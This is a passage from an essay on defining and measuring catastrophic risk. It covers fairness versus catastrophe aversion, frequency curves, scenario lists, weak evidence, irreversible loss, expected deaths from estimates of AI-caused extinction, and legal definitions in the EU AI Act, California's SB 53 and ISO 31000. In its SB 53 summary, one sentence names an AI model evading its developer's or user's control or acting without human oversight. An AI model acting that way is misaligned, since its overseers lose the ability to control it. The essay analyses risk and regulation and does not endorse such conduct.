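The probability that neither dies also rises, from 0.375 to 0.391. The fairer policy therefore makes both extreme outcomes more likely, including the one a catastrophe-averse person wants to avoid, in which both people die. Anyone who scores these policies with α above 1 will prefer the unequal one, while α below 1 favors the equal one. With α = 1 the two policies score the same, so ranking them by expected deaths doesn't favor the fairer policy either.

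*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a reply to Keeney, reports evidence on whether people prefer avoiding catastrophe or sharing risk equitably. It compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1/N chance of death for every member. In a large population, the independent risks leave about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two people do. Most respondents' preferences fitted catastrophe aversion rather than equity, unlike those in most of the other choice studies.

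Bernard and colleagues show that Keeney's conflict depends on the risks being independent. The equal policy, which gives each of the two people a 3/8 chance of dying, is fairer than the original situation. It is also less catastrophic if the two can never die together, but much more catastrophic if they can only die together. Hurricanes, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents tend to endanger many people at once, so a proof that assumes independent risks has limited relevance to them.

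Deaths from extinction are completely correlated, because everyone alive at the time dies together. Everyone also has the same chance of dying, so the risk is perfectly fair by Keeney's definition. A person who thinks it unfair must have something else in mind, such as the few people who profit from a dangerous technology, or the generations who would never be born.

### Curves and lists of scenarios

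A curve can show how often a hazard kills different numbers of people, without forcing anyone to choose an exponent. For each death toll N, it gives

F(N) = the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used such curves to compare reactors with dam failures, air crashes and other hazards. For hazard A, F(1) is 100 and F(2) is 0, because no accident kills more than one person. For hazard B, the dam, F(N) is 0.001 for every N up to 100,000. Adding up F(N) over all values of N gives the expected deaths, which are 100 a year for both hazards. Anyone who has the curve can therefore work out the average, but the average isn't enough to work out the curve. The main drawback of these curves is that they don't rank hazards when they cross. A is far more likely to cause at least one death in a given year, but B is more likely to kill two or more people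 in a single accident. A regulator who wants to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable curves has to decide how much rarer an accident must be if it kills ten times as many people, which is much the same decision as choosing α.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that contains more information still. To them, a risk is the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They write it as a set of triplets,

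R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequences. For the dam, the set is

{(bursts, 0.001, 100,000 deaths), (holds, 0.999, 0 deaths)}.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely mishap. They prefer "probability and consequence". The best argument for their definition is that it keeps the information people need to make a decision. Engineers can see which scenario to prevent, and the consequences can include injuries and damage to property or nature as well as deaths. People who disagree about how much each kind of harm matters can still use the same list of scenarios and consequences.

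Like curves, these lists don't rank hazards by themselves. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a decision-maker can reduce a list to one number, but warn that this discards much of the information. They also think it is a mistake to judge in isolation whether a risk is acceptable. A rational person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only if the same benefits aren't available more safely. On this view, the dam's risk becomes unacceptable as soon as someone discovers a cheap way to strengthen it.

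A more serious objection is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried about the scenarios its analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a final category, "other", for all the missing scenarios. They point out that analysts always know that nothing in this category has happened yet. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much this fact should reassure them.

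The result depends heavily on how much experience there is. Suppose an analyst begins by treating every possible yearly probability of an "other" disaster as equally plausible. After n years without one, Bayes' theorem gives a probability for the next year of

1 / (n + 2).

This forecast is about 0.2 percent for reactors with 500 years of combined operation and 20 percent for a technology that is three years old. The second figure would be absurd for most new technologies because the starting assumption is wrong and three years of experience are too few to correct it. Kaplan and Garrick expect rational people with the same information to agree on the risk. With so little evidence, they would agree only if they had also started with the same assumption.

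Kaplan and Garrick also note that the objection applies to the alternatives. A country that rejects reactors must get its electricity some other way, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong with that either.

### Weak evidence

Two probabilities can be equal even though one of them rests on much better evidence. Suppose that engineers know from 10,000 years of combined records that dams of one type burst about once every 1,000 years. For a dam of a new type, they think there is a 10 percent chance of a design flaw that would make it burst once every 100 years, and that it is otherwise completely safe. The new dam's yearly probability of bursting is

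0.10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000.

If both dams are above cities of the same size, their expected deaths are the same. But inspecting the new dam could show whether it has the flaw, and the owner could then repair it. Inspecting the old type for that flaw would achieve nothing. Reporting only expected deaths leaves out the best reason to inspect the new dam first.

Kaplan and Garrick deal with this by drawing a family of curves, one for each frequency that might be true. The Society for Risk Analysis, whose glossary committee Aven led, also lists the description (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the specified consequences, Q is a measure of how uncertain they are, usually a probability, and K is the knowledge behind both, including how strong it is. In the podcast, Aven gives the example of saying that a scenario is less than 1 percent likely, adding that the evidence is fairly weak, and showing that evidence.

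Aven's argument supports lay risk ratings on different grounds from Slovic's. Aven says that experts often restrict themselves to probabilities, expected values and past data, and leave out uncertainty that laypeople consider. Lay ratings could then reflect the risk better than expert ratings in some cases, even if dread has no place in a definition of risk. Aven doesn't think they always do, since feelings and poor information also influence them.

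His approach lacks a rule for weighing K against Q, so it doesn't determine whether a 1 percent chance with weak evidence is worse than a 2 percent chance with strong evidence. People who dislike a technology can always call the evidence weak. Aven himself warns that too much attention to possible surprises would make people so cautious that "nothing good would happen".

### Irreversible loss

None of the measures so far distinguishes between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than that between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. The two death tolls would be almost the same, but after the less deadly war, about 80 million of today's 8.2 billion people would survive and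 might rebuild.

Later philosophers put this difference into the definition itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom, a different author from the Ann Bostrom who compared expert and lay risk perceptions, had earlier used a similar definition. Both include permanent collapse and lasting tyranny as well as extinction. The risk on this definition is the probability

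P(permanent loss of humanity's potential).

Chauncey Starr assumed that societies find a reasonable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, but this can't work for a hazard if the first serious error leaves no chance to try again. This is the best argument for a definition of risk that distinguishes permanent losses from recoverable ones.

But a definition that counts only permanent loss doesn't help with most other decisions. The dam would score zero, and so would a war that killed four billion people if the survivors eventually recovered. Using the definition also requires judging what counts as permanent and how much humanity's future is worth.

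A more flexible option is to count future people along with those who die:

Σ pᵢ × (Nᵢ + Lᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the number of later lives that event i would prevent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom suggests that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, this makes

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

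People who think that never being born harms no one would set L at zero. Collecting more data about the hazard would not settle this disagreement.

### Human extinction by AI on each measure

The estimates of extinction caused by AI in the previous section ranged from the experts' 3 percent through the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to 1 in 30 million, the public's answer when asked for odds. To convert them into expected deaths a year, we can multiply each by a population of 8.2 billion and divide by the 78 years from 2022 to 2100:

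- 3 percent: 0.03 × 8.2 billion / 78 ≈ 3.2 million
- 0.38 percent: 0.0038 × 8.2 billion / 78 ≈ 400,000
- 1 in 30 million: 8.2 billion / 30 million / 78 ≈ 3.5

The calculation keeps the population constant and leaves out every AI disaster that falls short of extinction. For comparison, road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Extinction by AI reaches the same yearly figure at a probability of

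1.2 million × 78 / 8.2 billion ≈ 1.1 percent.

Someone who accepts the experts' 3 percent and counts only expected deaths should therefore rate AI as a greater risk than road traffic, even without considering dread, future generations or catastrophic potential. Even the superforecasters' figure gives a third as many expected deaths as road traffic. At a probability of about 1 in a million, AI would equal hazard A, which causes 100 deaths a year. So an expert can't easily justify a low risk rating for AI just by counting expected deaths. The expert must also think extinction very improbable, or be rating something else, such as past deaths or personal risk.

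The next table compares extinction with road traffic on other measures. It counts each road death as a separate accident, so road traffic scores 1.2 million a year whatever the exponent.

| Measure | Yearly score of extinction at 3 percent | Probability by 2100 at which extinction equals roads |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 0 | None |
| Expected deaths | 3.2 million | 1.1 percent |
| Large events weighted up (α = 1.2) | About 300 million | 0.012 percent |
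| Large events weighted down (α = 0.8) | About 33,000 | None |

In the last row, even certain extinction would score lower than roads:

(8.2 billion)^0.8 / 78 ≈ 1.1 million.

Few people would accept that another 78 years of road deaths are worse than the end of humanity. An exponent of 0.8 may describe how people choose between train accidents, but this result is a strong reason not to use it for global disasters.

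Future generations change the figures even more. With 10¹⁶ later lives at stake, a probability of 1 in 30 million comes to

10¹⁶ / 30 million / 78 ≈ 4.3 million lives a year,

which is more than the 3.2 million expected deaths from a 3 percent chance when only the present population counts. Imagine one person who thinks extinction very unlikely but counts future lives, and another who thinks it 900,000 times as likely but doesn't count them. They would arrive at similar risk scores. A survey that asked only for a rating would show them in agreement, although they differ enormously in both belief and definition.

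### Tiny and unreliable probabilities

Probabilities of 3 percent and 0.38 percent are not tiny. Spread over 78 years, they are roughly 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. The worst meltdown in the 1985 calculation that Hansson quotes had a probability of only 1 in 100 million per reactor each year, and analysts still counted the deaths it would cause. Many people distrust sums like these because a tiny probability, multiplied by an enormous loss, can outweigh everything else. That objection applies to the 1 in 30 million figure, which produces a large total only if future generations count.

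A better objection is that people's estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. Changing the question's format and adding some examples moved the public's estimate by a factor of 600,000. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, think that even experienced professionals need practice before they can judge probabilities below 1 percent. If people can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, an expected death toll calculated from their answers has no precise meaning.

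But an unreliable probability is not a small one. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that the experts' 3 percent is right and a 90 percent chance that 1 in 30 million is right. The combined probability is about

0.10 × 0.03 = 0.3 percent,

or some 315,000 expected deaths a year. Doubt about the experts reduces the figure tenfold and still leaves it far above that of most hazards. To reach a negligible figure, this person would need to be almost certain that the experts are wrong, which is hard to justify when the evidence is poor.

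Tiny calculated probabilities deserve suspicion for a similar reason. In an example adapted from Hansson, an accident happens only if two safety valves fail, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 250,000. But bad maintenance or extreme heat could affect both valves. If the second valve fails in half the cases in which the first one does, the chance is

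1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1,000,

which is 250 times higher. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for the habit of treating such decisions like bets at a roulette table, where the odds are known. He thinks that most decisions about new technology are more like walking into an unexplored jungle.

The same reasoning can prove too much. If doubt always leaves some probability of disaster, anyone can demand action by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts of existential risks would save a massive expected number of lives even if forecasters learned only a little. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If better forecasts lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, they would save

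8.2 billion / 100,000 = 82,000 expected lives.

But nobody could measure a change that small, so people could make the same claim for almost any project with some connection to human survival.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, how unstable such totals can become. If the probability of ever worse outcomes falls too slowly, the expected loss can grow without limit. A simple version uses disasters of different sizes. Suppose that one which kills 1,000 people has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only five times rarer. The expected deaths from each size are then

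10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640,

with the last figure coming from a disaster that kills a billion people. This disaster has a yearly probability of about 1 in 1.6 million, and it contributes half of the total of 1,270. The analysts' result depends mainly on the event they know least about. The size of the world's population puts a ceiling on deaths, but counting future lives raises that ceiling enormously.

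Hansson suggests four informal tests for deciding when a poorly understood danger deserves attention. One is whether the uncertainty is lopsided. Building another bridge between Sweden and Denmark, for example, might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might not building it, and the two possibilities cancel out. The other tests are whether the technology is new, whether its effects are unlimited in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system that may not recover.

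His examples show that the tests can count against a fear as well as for it. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might turn all the Earth's water into polywater and end life. If scientists had heeded the warning, they would have stopped the experiments that showed polywater doesn't exist. Physicists also worried that new particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would swallow the planet. They rejected this fear because particles from space have always struck the Earth at the same or higher energies without destroying it.

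Advanced AI passes most of these tests. It is new, people can copy software across the world, and it affects economies and governments that may not recover easily. It also has no natural precedent, unlike the accelerators' collisions, which cosmic particles had already produced. The lopsidedness test is harder to pass because AI might also prevent disasters, for example by helping to stop a pandemic. Anyone who uses expected deaths to argue against developing AI has to subtract the lives it would be expected to save.

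The objection is therefore a good reason to reject precise totals, and to not let a probability of 1 in 30 million decide policy because of 10¹⁶ imagined lives, but it doesn't justify treating a probability near 1 percent as zero. For a disaster that is improbable, enormous and irreversible, Kaplan and Garrick's list is the best starting point if each scenario also records whether people could recover and how strong the evidence is. Anyone can calculate expected deaths from the list for a first comparison with other hazards. People who want to give large events or future lives more weight can do so openly, so others can see how much that choice affects the result.

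### Definitions in law and standards

Lawmakers need definitions that companies and courts can apply, and they have chosen much shorter ones. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). This definition includes the two elements that nearly every formal definition shares, and it covers small harms as well as disasters, but it doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Ann Bostrom lists several rules that experts use, including the worst possible outcome, the expected loss, and a weighted mixture of features of the whole range of outcomes. The dam and hazard A are equally risky by expected loss, but the dam is far riskier by worst outcome. A regulator could adopt either rule and still follow the Act's wording.

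The Act has a separate term, "systemic risk", for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers models that have a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach, or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll, so it can include gradual damage that never causes a single large accident. But the word "foreseeable" makes it a poor fit for the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The Act's definition of risk doesn't mention irreversibility, though its definition of a serious incident includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

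California's law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of harm. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with the most computing power. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

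The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it could carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, nor does harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

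California's definition equates $1 billion in property damage with harm to 50 people, or $20 million per person. The 2025 survey of AI risk experts used $100,000 per death, so a purely financial loss has to be much larger, relative to the human toll, to qualify in California. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, because California also counts serious injuries.

The threshold captures the possibility of many casualties at once, which an annual average hides. A hazard like A would never qualify, even if it killed thousands of people a year one at a time. But the definition doesn't distinguish between 51 deaths and the end of humanity. If risk were measured by the yearly probability of crossing the threshold, the dam, at 1 in 1,000, would seem a greater risk than extinction, which at 3 percent by 2100 is only about 1 in 2,600 a year.

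Using SB 53 to rank hazards would be a misuse of the law. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. A low threshold is sensible for deciding what companies must report, because it also covers smaller accidents that might warn of a larger one. It is harder to decide what counts as a "material" risk when the probability of a disaster may be 3 percent or 1 in 30 million, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk gives no figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its review doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

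ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk most broadly, as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". This can cover dangers that nobody can quantify and any kind of loss, including the loss of future generations. The Society for Risk Analysis notes that people can interpret the definition in different ways. Aven adds that the standard doesn't deal with resilience, the ability to recover after a surprise.

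The definition's greatest weakness for catastrophes is that it doesn't specify whose objectives count. A city would presumably aim to keep its residents alive, but the company that owns the dam above it might list only electricity output and profit as objectives, and could then leave most of the 100,000 deaths out of its assessment.
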